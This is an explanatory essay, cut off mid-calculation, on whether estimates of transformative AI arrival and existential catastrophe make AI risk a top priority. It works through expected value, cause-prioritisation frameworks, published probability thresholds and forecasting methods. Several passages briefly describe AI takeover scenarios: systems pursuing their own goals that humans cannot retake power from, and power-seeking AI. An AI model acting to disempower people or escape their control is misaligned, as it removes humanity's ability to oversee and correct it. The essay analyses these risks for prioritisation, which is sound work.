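# Are the Probabilities of Transformative AI and Existential Catastrophe High Enough to Make AI a Top Priority?

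## The claim that AI deserves top priority, and the terms it rests on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Since the mid-2010s, some philanthropists, researchers and career advisers have argued that transformative AI could well arrive within a few decades, that it could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing this deserves more effort than global health, climate change or any other cause. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a major priority in 2016. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, has ranked AI risk first among the world's problems, also since 2016.

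In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Transformative AI is likely enough to arrive within about 30 years.
2. If it arrives, it carries a large enough chance of existential catastrophe this century.
3. Work done now can reduce that chance.
4. So AI should come first.

Each use of "enough" refers to a threshold, the minimum probability that would justify a given decision. The argument does not determine where that threshold lies.

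The argument also has a logical gap, because its conclusion ranks AI above every other problem while its premises are about AI alone. Someone could accept all three premises and still hold that engineered pandemics are nearly as dangerous and would take much less effort to prevent. The argument therefore needs a comparative premise, that the best available work on AI does more good, for the same effort, than the best available work on anything else. Published versions usually add this premise at the end. Zershaaneh Qureshi's February 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, has five steps: AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields; this could transform society; the transformation could be very fast; it would raise major challenges, some of them existential; and work on those challenges is "tractable but neglected". The first three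 steps are about what could happen, so a reader may accept them and still think these outcomes very unlikely.

The case for working on AI risk does not depend entirely on the first premise. 80,000 Hours points out that a system good only at biology could help someone design a pathogen, whether or not AI ever transforms the economy. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 post that set out Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI risk, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the cause would still have been a focus area, though a less urgent one, if the chance of transformative AI in the next 20 years had been negligible.

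### What "transformative AI" means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term twice. The rough definition is the one above: AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which a system meets by fitting any of these descriptions:

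- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

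An observer could check the description about jobs and wages at the time, but only later historians could judge the other two. Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. For instance, an AI able to do most jobs might not change much if laws kept it out of them.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They tended to picture too small a change, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had accustomed them to a much milder claim. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than any due to the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, and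 larger than those due to the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. AI that mattered only as much as the computer has would therefore not qualify as transformative. However, the full effects of transformative AI need not be visible by the forecast date. Muehlhauser compares that date to 1810, when the industrial revolution's eventual impact may already have been more or less guaranteed, though most of it had yet to happen.

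"Transformative" describes AI's effect on the world, while two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe what a system can do. AGI is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work about as well as people. Surveys and forecasting sites each word this definition differently, and the wording affects the answers they get. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Either would probably be transformative, but Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than both. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology enough to qualify while remaining poor at much else. Transformative AI is therefore easier to reach than AGI, and a forecast of one should not be used as a forecast of the other.

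### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Even extinction takes some care to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes that humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, so the extinction that matters is premature extinction. And if our descendants evolved into another species with lives as rich as ours, the end of *Homo sapiens* would be no reason to mourn. Greaves arrives at the definition "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", then argues that this is still too narrow to cover every existential catastrophe. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery. In both cases people survive but lose most of what the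 future could have held.

The most discussed form of AI existential catastrophe short of extinction is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses control over its future. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* describes a world run according to whatever goals the AI systems happen to have, where people could not retake power because the systems would be so much more capable. A small group that used AI to seize and keep power over everyone else could do similar damage.

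People disagree about whether disempowerment is always a catastrophe. Some hold that AI systems might be worthy successors. 80,000 Hours answers that humanity should have a choice, and should not lose its future because developers failed to control what they built. Greaves holds that a takeover by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if it leads to large numbers of beings with good lives. A forecaster who counts every kind of disempowerment as a catastrophe will therefore report a higher risk than one who counts only extinction, even if both expect the same events.

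Forecasting studies often ask about a less severe event, a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. At today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. COVID-19, which most likely killed more than 20 million people, was far below that threshold. Humanity would probably recover from most events of that size, so the probability of a global catastrophe cannot be used as the probability of an existential catastrophe.

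### Probability and expected value

The probabilities in this debate are subjective. They measure how confident a person is, given what that person knows, because the chance of an AI catastrophe can't be calculated from past cases. Such probabilities are usually interpreted as fair betting odds. If you think there is a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2056, you would consider $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it arrives by then, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. At 10%, the fair price is $10, or odds of nine to one against.

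A bet on extinction can only be a thought experiment. Bostrom remarked in *Existential risks* (2002) that only a fool would bet on it, since nobody gets paid either way. A person can still estimate the probability by imagining an urn of 100 balls, one of them red, and asking whether extinction seems more or less likely than drawing the red ball. They can then change how many of the 100 balls are red until the two seem equally likely.

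A subjective probability isn't necessarily arbitrary, but the number alone doesn't show how well supported it is. Karnofsky, who put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, distinguished sheer guesses from estimates that had survived a long investigation that could have overturned them.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another happens. To find the chance that transformative AI arrives *and* leads to catastrophe, multiply the chance of arrival by the chance of catastrophe given arrival. With a 50% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives:

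0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5%.

These figures are for illustration only. The sum is easy, and people get it wrong in at least three ways.

One mistake is to count the chance of arrival twice. If a survey's 5% is already the overall chance of catastrophe, multiplying it by the 50% chance of arrival wrongly halves the risk to 2.5%. Another is to treat the risk over 30 years as the risk for the whole century. A 50% chance of arrival within 30 years leaves out AI that arrives later but before 2100. If there is a further 25% chance of arrival in that later period, and the AI is just as dangerous, this adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk this century.

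The third mistake is harder to spot, and it comes from the breadth of the word "transformative". Karnofsky thought that a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI, and not for everything that would count as transformative. Suppose the 10% is really a judgement about superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving in the period. Then this route to catastrophe contributes 3%, and the figure of 5% came from multiplying the probability of one thing by the danger of another. (Milder forms of transformative AI would add something, but it needs its own estimate.)

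Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Relative and absolute reductions in risk are easy to confuse. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.5% is a relative reduction of 10% but an absolute reduction of half a percentage point. Reading "a 10% reduction" as ten percentage points would imply a negative risk and overstate the benefit twentyfold.

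That expected loss counts only people now alive. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, would count far more people. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* illustrates the difference by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. For the present generation, the second war is only about 1% worse. If future generations count, it is vastly worse, because nobody comes after it. Many people who put AI first are longtermists, but the four-line argument does not mention future people, and whether it needs to count them depends on the numbers.

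### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

An expected loss of 400 million lives shows that a problem is big. It does not show what another dollar would achieve. For that, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, building on earlier work at Open Philanthropy, splits the good done by an extra dollar (or an extra worker) into three factors:

- *Scale*: how much good would come of solving the problem, or a given share of it.
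- *Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability: what share of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve.
- *Neglectedness*: how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents, which depends on how little the problem already receives.

Multiply the three, and the shares and percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar.

In a hypothetical example, solving one problem would be worth 1,000 units of good and solving another would be worth 100. The world spends $10 billion a year on the larger problem and $100 million on the smaller, and doubling the spending on either would solve a tenth of it. The extra $10 billion would therefore do 100 units of good, and the extra $100 million would do 10. Per dollar, the extra spending on the smaller problem would do ten times as much good.

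Low tractability can outweigh a problem's scale and neglectedness. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve, which 80,000 Hours counts as a major point against working on it now. The framework also uses expected value to assess tractability, so a 10% chance of solving an entire problem scores the same as a certain 10% reduction. AI safety research can therefore score well even though it may well achieve nothing, but its score depends heavily on a guess about its chance of success. Tractability was Karnofsky's biggest reservation about the cause, and he warned in the same post that attempts to help could easily do harm, for example by causing alarm that led to premature regulation. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that the work reduces risk on balance.

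Neglectedness changes fastest. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. A 2025 count found 1,100, and 80,000 Hours now puts the number working on major AI risks at a few thousand. These counts do not cover quite the same people, but suppose the field has grown tenfold. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem. One more person would then add about a tenth as much as in 2022, unless the risk has grown or the work has become more productive. 80,000 Hours believes the risk has probably grown, because powerful systems now look closer. An old ranking cannot show whether it has grown enough to make up for the larger workforce.

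The essay *Against neglectedness*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how the 80,000 Hours framework defines solvability and neglectedness, and to how much weight it gives neglectedness. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons. A problem's rating also depends on how narrowly it is defined. "Combating malaria" will look better than "global health", because malaria is one of the most promising parts of global health, and a hand-picked research programme in AI safety will look better than "AI risk" as a whole. A fair comparison between fields would use the most promising part of each.

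### Three meanings of "top priority"

People who agree on every number so far may still disagree about whether AI is the top priority, because "top priority" can mean at least three things.

The claim that AI deserves top priority can mean that AI is the largest risk, which depends on probability and harm but not on cost. 80,000 Hours makes this kind of claim when it reports that a catastrophe caused by AI seems the most likely of the potentially existential threats it has reviewed.

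"Top priority" can mean that AI is the best use of the next dollar or the next career. Whether it is depends on what the money or the person would otherwise do. For money, the break-even point is the probability of catastrophe at which a dollar spent on reducing it does as much good as a dollar spent on the best alternative. The answer can differ between resources. In 2016 Karnofsky was committing more to AI than to Open Philanthropy's other causes, but chiefly in senior staff time, and he was not sure of finding large grants to make. The answer can also differ between people. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so a gifted epidemiologist might do more good by staying in epidemiology even if AI is the better cause for most people.

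"Top priority" can also mean that AI has first claim on governments' attention. Governments can fund many things at once, but leaders and legislatures have time for only a few issues. Governments can also compel action, which donors can't. Advocates often cite a 2023 statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and signed by hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which would put it near the top of the list but not necessarily first.

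Evidence that would establish one of these claims may do little to support the others. A 5% chance of catastrophe could be ample reason for a government to set up an office to study the danger, without settling whether a donor should spend the next million dollars on AI or on malaria nets at a known price.

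## Choosing the threshold: how high is high enough

Each published threshold for AI risk is meant for some decision and makes little sense without it. A 1% chance of disaster may be ample reason to read about a danger but a poor reason to move half a charity's budget. Thresholds also refer to different events. Some writers give the probability that a kind of AI arrives, and others the probability that it causes a catastrophe, so a 1% threshold for one event can be much easier to meet than a 1% threshold for the other.

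### Enough to investigate

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell sets a very low bar. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, offers an "ultra-minimal argument" that runs roughly like this:

1. Humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it.
3. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.
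4. So AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

Chappell sets the threshold in the third step, counting a risk as credible if there is "even a 1% chance that, within a decade" people develop a technology they can't be confident of surviving.

That 1% is the chance that the technology arrives. Chappell doesn't estimate how dangerous it would be if it did. If the chance of catastrophe given its arrival were 10%, someone exactly at the threshold would put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. Such a low threshold is defensible because it only has to justify making some response rather than ignoring the subject. Chappell explains in a footnote that the argument is for people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all, and leaves the form of the response to further debate.

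One commenter replied that even a 1% chance would not make AI safety a good cause. The commenter argued that companies, universities and some governments already take the risk seriously, and that researchers can't make a technology safe before it exists. These points are relevant to whether a donor should add money, but they don't show that society should have spent nothing, which is the position Chappell was arguing against.

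David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, raises a more awkward objection about where the 1% comes from. He describes an argument he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. A critic says that some claim about the future is implausible and lacks evidence, and the defender answers that it must have at least a 1% chance, which is enough when the stakes are this high. Thorstad (2025) points out in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that the defender has still given no evidence. Anyone can invent a future in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols without end, but no one has to give that story a 1% chance. Of the countless stories like this, at most 100 that exclude one another can have a 1% chance each. Using the move repeatedly also lowers the joint probability, since two independent claims at 1% each have only a 0.01% chance of both being true.

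Chappell replied that the 1% in the post Thorstad criticised only illustrated how expected value works, and that the carol scenario is far less credible than the claims at issue. Most of those claims were about the far future. The objection applies to AI thresholds only where people assert the minimum without giving a reason.

### Enough to make AI a funder's priority

Karnofsky had already rejected this reasoning in 2016, writing that being unable to prove a probability is very low is not an argument that it is reasonably high. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

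Karnofsky looked first at surveys. The one he trusted most, from 2014, asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He gave this limited weight because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not look especially long, and no item on it clearly needed decades of trial and error. Together, the views of the people working on the list pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

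This is some defence against Thorstad's complaint, because the inquiry could have lowered the estimate. Karnofsky wrote that a longer and more varied list would have done so, as would lower figures from the advisers. He also checked that he wasn't assigning 10% to anything that sounded possible. For example, he gave no more than 5% to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. The evidence is the weak point, because the three advisers were his friends and early in their careers, and the conversations were private. Karnofsky did not expect outsiders to find the post convincing.

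Karnofsky used his 10% estimate to decide whether AI should rank near the top of Open Philanthropy's causes. AI would probably have stayed a focus area and received some money anyway. He considered 10% high enough for that ranking, but he never named the probability at which AI would have lost its place, which might have been 8% or 2%. His estimate also covers only the arrival of transformative AI, so danger and tractability need separate estimates.

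### Enough to choose a career

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, proposed a threshold for catastrophe itself. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, was writing for people who introduce newcomers to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought they spent too long on the moral philosophy of future generations. Most of the movement's practical conclusions, he argued, follow from either of two claims:

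- AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime.
- Biological risks, such as an engineered pandemic, have at least a 0.1% chance of doing so.

Nanda was thinking about whether to spend a career on one of these problems. He does not identify as a longtermist and gives more weight to people alive now. There are about 8 billion of them, so a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.1% chance is 8 million. Both figures are alarming even without counting future generations.

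The tenfold difference between the two numbers is odd. If a 0.1% chance of extinction from a pathogen is enough to justify a career, a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI should be enough too, unless AI risk is ten times harder to reduce or ten times less neglected. Nanda doesn't argue that either is true. He seems to have set each figure at a level he could comfortably defend. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%, and he called 0.1% a reasonable lower bound for biology, a field he knew less well. He thinks probabilities at least this high are sufficient, but lower ones may be too.

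Nanda argues that small chances of disaster deserve effort by pointing out that people want bridges and planes to be far safer than 99.9%. The comparison supports doing something about AI risk, but it is a weaker argument for making it a career. Bridge engineers know how to make a bridge safer and roughly what it costs, while a newcomer to AI safety may spend decades on research that turns out not to help. Nanda also grants that someone could accept his figures and still reasonably think climate change, global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem. His threshold makes AI a serious career option, but he does not compare it with those problems to show that it should come first.

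### Enough to move a budget

On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund, a grant-maker within the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a contest for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund already took AI seriously and wanted to check whether it had judged the size of the problem correctly. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, gave his own probability for each of three propositions and the levels that would significantly alter the fund's thinking. An analysis that moved his probability to one of those levels would win $500,000. For two of the propositions, a larger shift would win $1.5 million.

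| Proposition | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 bars | $1.5 million bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% and 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% and 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30%, no upper bar | none |

Beckstead defined AGI broadly as AI that could, for $25 an hour or less, do any job a person can do, or any AI that transformed the world as profoundly as that would.

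To compare these figures with Nanda's, multiply the danger given AGI by the chance that AGI arrives by 2070. Beckstead did not state that chance, but a straight line between his figures for 2043 and 2100 gives

20% + 40% × 27/57 ≈ 39%.

He described his actual distribution as a rough trapezoid, with about twice as much probability per year at the start as at the end of the century. That shape gives about 41%, so the straight line does little harm. Holding the chance of arrival at 39%, the overall risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 is:

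| Danger if AGI arrives by 2070 | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 75% (upper $1.5 million bar) | 29% |
| 35% (upper $500,000 bar) | 14% |
| 15% (Beckstead's estimate) | 5.8% |
| 7% (lower $500,000 bar) | 2.7% |
| 3% (lower $1.5 million bar) | 1.2% |

The fund was offering half a million dollars for an argument that would cut the overall risk from roughly 6% to roughly 3%. Someone applying Nanda's 1% threshold would do nothing differently after such a cut. An argument at the boundary for the largest prize would have left the risk at 1.2%, still above the threshold. If two separate arguments had halved every chance of arrival and brought the danger down to 7%, the overall risk would still have been about 1.4%.

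Nanda's 1% is for extinction, while Beckstead's 15% also covers existential catastrophes short of extinction. If extinction made up less than about a third of the 2.7%, its risk would fall below Nanda's threshold. But Nanda says a collapse of civilisation would also be bad enough to make averting it a worthy goal for his life.

People disagree about how much halving the probability matters because they face different decisions. Someone choosing a career has to decide whether to work on AI, and the answer is the same for any probability well above the threshold. A funder has to decide how much money to give each cause, and any change in the probability can change that amount.

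Suppose a fund with $100 million puts the danger from AI at 15% and thinks it best to split the money equally between AI and pandemics. Suppose also that returns diminish logarithmically in both causes and that the value of AI work is proportional to the danger. The best split then gives AI a share of *p*/(*p* + 15), where *p* is the danger in per cent. AI gets about $32 million if the danger is 7%, $70 million if it is 35%, and about $17 million if it is 3%. The fund keeps working on AI in all three cases, but its AI budget changes by at least $18 million. A fall from 15% to 14% would change the budget by less than $2 million.

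Small changes in probability matter even less than the sums they move suggest. In a comment on the Future Fund's announcement, Owen Cotton-Barratt imagined a funder who thinks AI is equally likely to come soon or late and splits its budget evenly between the two cases. If the odds become 51 to 49, the funder moves 1% of the budget to work that is now about 1% more valuable. A shift ten times as large moves 10% of the budget to work about 10% more valuable, so the gain is a hundred times greater. By this reasoning, an argument that gets a tenth of the way to one of the fund's bars is worth about a hundredth of one that gets all the way. Beckstead gave simpler reasons for rewarding only large changes, which have clearer consequences for the fund's work and are easier for judges to recognise.

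The contest was narrower than the decision it was meant to inform. A forum user called weeatquince complained that the strongest objections to funding AI might be out of scope, such as that nobody can do much about the risk or that another risk is more pressing. Michael Dickens had made much the same point. According to another comment on Beckstead's post, persuading him to lower his estimate of the danger from 15% to 1.5% would be very hard, but persuading him that solving the problem would cost ten times as much as he thought might be much easier. Either change would reduce the good done per dollar by a factor of ten. Beckstead replied that he had wanted to start with something the fund could explain and judge cleanly. That is understandable in a contest, but a funder who monitors only the probabilities may miss the input most likely to be wrong.

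Nobody found out whether the Future Fund had set its thresholds correctly, because FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy announced its own contest. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) opened it the following March with $225,000 in prizes and two of the original questions, on AGI by 2043 and on catastrophe given AGI by 2070. It drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed six winners, including an argument that financial markets did not expect advanced AI within 30 years and an essay by Alex Bates on uncertainty in AI forecasts. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views. Schukraft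 did not report that the entries or the tournament had changed Open Philanthropy's own probabilities.

### Does the exact figure matter?

The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* takes the opposite view from the Future Fund. P(doom) is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The post argues that once this passes 1%, AI is already the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and the other risks each seem to fall below 1%. Learning where P(doom) lies between 1% and 99% would then change little, because the same research projects would be worth trying as fast as possible either way.

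The first half of this argument depends on the other risks really being below 1%. The argument also treats the largest risk as the top priority. A commenter named Dagon replied that the value of working on a risk depends on how much that work can change it. The author agreed, saying that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would each make the expected value of the future ten times greater, so the starting point hardly matters.

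That arithmetic is wrong for the first case. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which makes the expected value of the future 1.1 times as great. Cutting it from 99% to 90% raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, a tenfold increase. Both cuts are nine percentage points, so they are equally good for someone counting expected lives. But that doesn't settle whether the same effort would achieve an equal reduction at both ends of the range.

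The threshold depends heavily on how the work affects the risk. A given programme might remove a fixed share of whatever risk exists, say a tenth. Or it might reduce the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, which assumes that near-certain disasters are hard to avert. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% risk has odds of 1, and cutting those odds by a tenth brings the risk down to 47.4%.) Neither model comes from data, but they show what the disagreement is about.

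| Starting risk | Reduction if work removes a tenth of the risk | Reduction if work removes a tenth of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 2.6 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 1 point |
| 99% | 9.9 points | 0.1 points |

If work removes a fixed share of the risk, the post's claim is badly wrong, because the same programme does 99 times as much good when the risk is 99% as when it is 1%. The claim is closer to right under the odds model, where the programme does about as much good at 10% as at 90%, and almost three times as much at 50%. But in both models the programme does nine or ten times as much good at 10% as at 1%. The difference between 1% and 10% therefore matters whichever model is right, and several of the published estimates and thresholds fall in that range.

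Some decisions depend more heavily on the exact probability. A commenter who works on prioritisation said that robust and widely credible estimates would be worth more to him than billions of dollars for risk reduction, partly because they can determine whether an action helps or harms. His example was racing to build AGI before a rival. Suppose a year's delay for safety testing would remove a tenth of the risk of an accidental catastrophe, but the chance of a hostile rival getting ahead would add expected harm equal to half a percentage point of that risk. If the accident risk is 1%, the delay removes 0.1 points and adds the equivalent of 0.5, so it is a mistake. If the risk is 20%, the delay removes 2 points and is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is 5%, so someone who knows only that the risk is "above 1%" can't tell whether to delay. The post's author replied that in a perfect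 world a 1% chance of extinction would already make everybody very cautious. That may be so, but being cautious doesn't settle which option to choose when both carry a risk of catastrophe.

How precise an estimate of the risk needs to be depends on who is using it. The Effective Altruism Forum question *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* lists the main possibilities: a single cut-off, a choice between orders of magnitude such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, or something finer. Someone deciding whether to investigate the risk only needs to know whether it is above a cut-off. A funder dividing a budget needs to know the risk to within about a factor of two, and someone comparing it with another catastrophic risk may need a more precise estimate.

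P(doom) is also hard to use for these purposes because, as a commenter on *stop talking about p doom* observed, forecasters usually give the figure without stating what they assume people will do about the risk in the meantime. A forecaster who expects strict international regulation might give 3%, and one who expects none might give 20%, even if they agree about the technology. A funder needs the difference between the risk with the extra work and the risk without it, and a single P(doom) provides neither estimate.

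### Quoting only the lower bound

"At least 1%" is easier to defend than "about 15%" and may be enough for a yes-or-no decision, but it can still mislead. In a 2021 discussion of Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which put the risk by 2070 at about 5%, a commenter whom others address as Rob wrote that effective altruists had a record of understating AI risk in public. He cited Karnofsky's "at least 10%". Rob could see why Karnofsky would give only the lower bound, since it was easier to argue for and enough to justify the actions he wanted. But Rob complained that readers never learned Karnofsky's actual estimate and came away anchored to the lowest number Karnofsky considered reasonable.

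Rob's other main example was a 2017 summary in which 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, perhaps existential, catastrophe from AI within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. He believed more than 80% of specialists would have put it above 10%. Carlsmith doubted this because it did not match what the specialists he consulted had told him, and another commenter offered to bet against it. Rob also did not measure what readers took away from the lower bounds, so the anchoring is plausible but unproven.

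Carlsmith agreed that people deciding what to worry about should look at the higher estimates, to be cautious. But he wanted to keep that decision separate from estimating the probability. Inflating a best guess for the sake of caution would also mislead people, he thought, and he had tried to avoid bias in both directions.

Confusing a lower bound with a best guess matters little for a person deciding whether to look into AI risk, but it matters a lot for a funder. Nanda published both, writing that the risk is at least 1% and probably 10–20%. If we now assume that the hypothetical fund would split its $100 million equally between AI and pandemics at an overall risk of 15%, mistaking Nanda's 1% for his best guess would lead it to give AI about $6 million instead of $50 million.

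## Estimating the chance of transformative AI by the mid-2050s

The argument's first premise concerns whether transformative AI will arrive within about 30 years, which now means by 2056. Forecasters have no past cases to count, so they rely on how long people have been trying to build such systems, how fast computing power is growing, what experts expect, and how quickly AI is improving on tests.

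### Starting from decades of failure

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made an estimate using almost no information about AI itself. He imagined someone who went into isolation when work on AI began in 1956 and has since heard only how long people have tried, how much effort they have made, and that they have not yet succeeded. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky traces the method to the sunrise problem of estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow when all you know is that it has risen every day so far.

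The standard solution to that problem is Laplace's rule. After *n* years of failure, it puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

By 2021 people had been trying to build AGI for 65 years, so the rule puts the chance of success in the 15 years to 2036 at 15/81, or about 19%. That is probably too high, because the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone who thinks the first year's chance was only 1 in 300 would replace the 1 in the formula with 299 and get 15/379, or 4%. Davidson also measured effort in researchers' time and in computing power, which have grown so fast that the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made. His best guess for the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 (within a range of 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

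These figures show that decades of unfulfilled promises of AGI, a common reason for doubting forecasts, are only weak evidence about the next 30 years. Repeating the two calculations from the end of 2026 gives a 30% chance of success by 2056 for someone who starts from even odds, and 8% for someone who starts from 1 in 300. But the method counts only successes and failures, so it treats a program that can barely play draughts the same as one that writes most of a company's software. Its result is a starting point that anyone who knows something about current systems should adjust.

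Economic history gives an equally imprecise starting point. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden transformation look unlikely, but over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated. One Open Philanthropy projection of that longer trend put explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. Another of its reports found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

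### Computing power and the 2021 estimates

Open Philanthropy's "biological anchors" method, which Ajeya Cotra developed, starts with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. The forecaster then uses the computing power needed to train past AI models to estimate how much it would take to train a model that performs as much computation as the brain on the hardest tasks people do. Finally, the forecaster projects when somebody will be able to afford that much computing power.

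Comparing a brain with a trained model can show when a shortage of computing power should stop being an obstacle to transformative AI, but other obstacles may remain. The comparison could also easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which would move the estimated date by years.

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, put the methods side by side in 2021 and gave his own overall estimate:

| Method | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
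|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

Linear interpolation between Karnofsky's estimates for 2036 and 2060 gives roughly a 43% chance of transformative AI by 2056. He had already used his 10% estimate for 2036 in 2016, when he was deciding whether AI should be a priority. These estimates are outdated because they predate ChatGPT, but people still quote them.

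The agreement between rows of the table is weaker evidence than it seems. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the organisation that produced much of the analysis, although outside specialists had reviewed several of the reports. In the survey, a minority of the researchers answered a slightly different question and gave much later dates. Karnofsky also doubted that AI researchers were the right people to ask. He compared asking them to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions, because such companies know part of the subject but forecasting is a different job. There was no established field of experts on the question.

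### What the expert panel expects

The closest thing to such a field today is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers forecasting questions every month. It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also includes about 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. The organisers chose the experts for their standing, so the panel isn't a random sample of any profession. Unlike in a one-off survey, the organisers can ask the same people the same question again and check the short-term forecasts against events.

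The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
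- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens at all, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a 50% chance by 2047 on the same assumption.

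To get a 30-year probability, start with the dates. The year 2056 is six of the 15 years from 2050 to 2065, so a straight line gives

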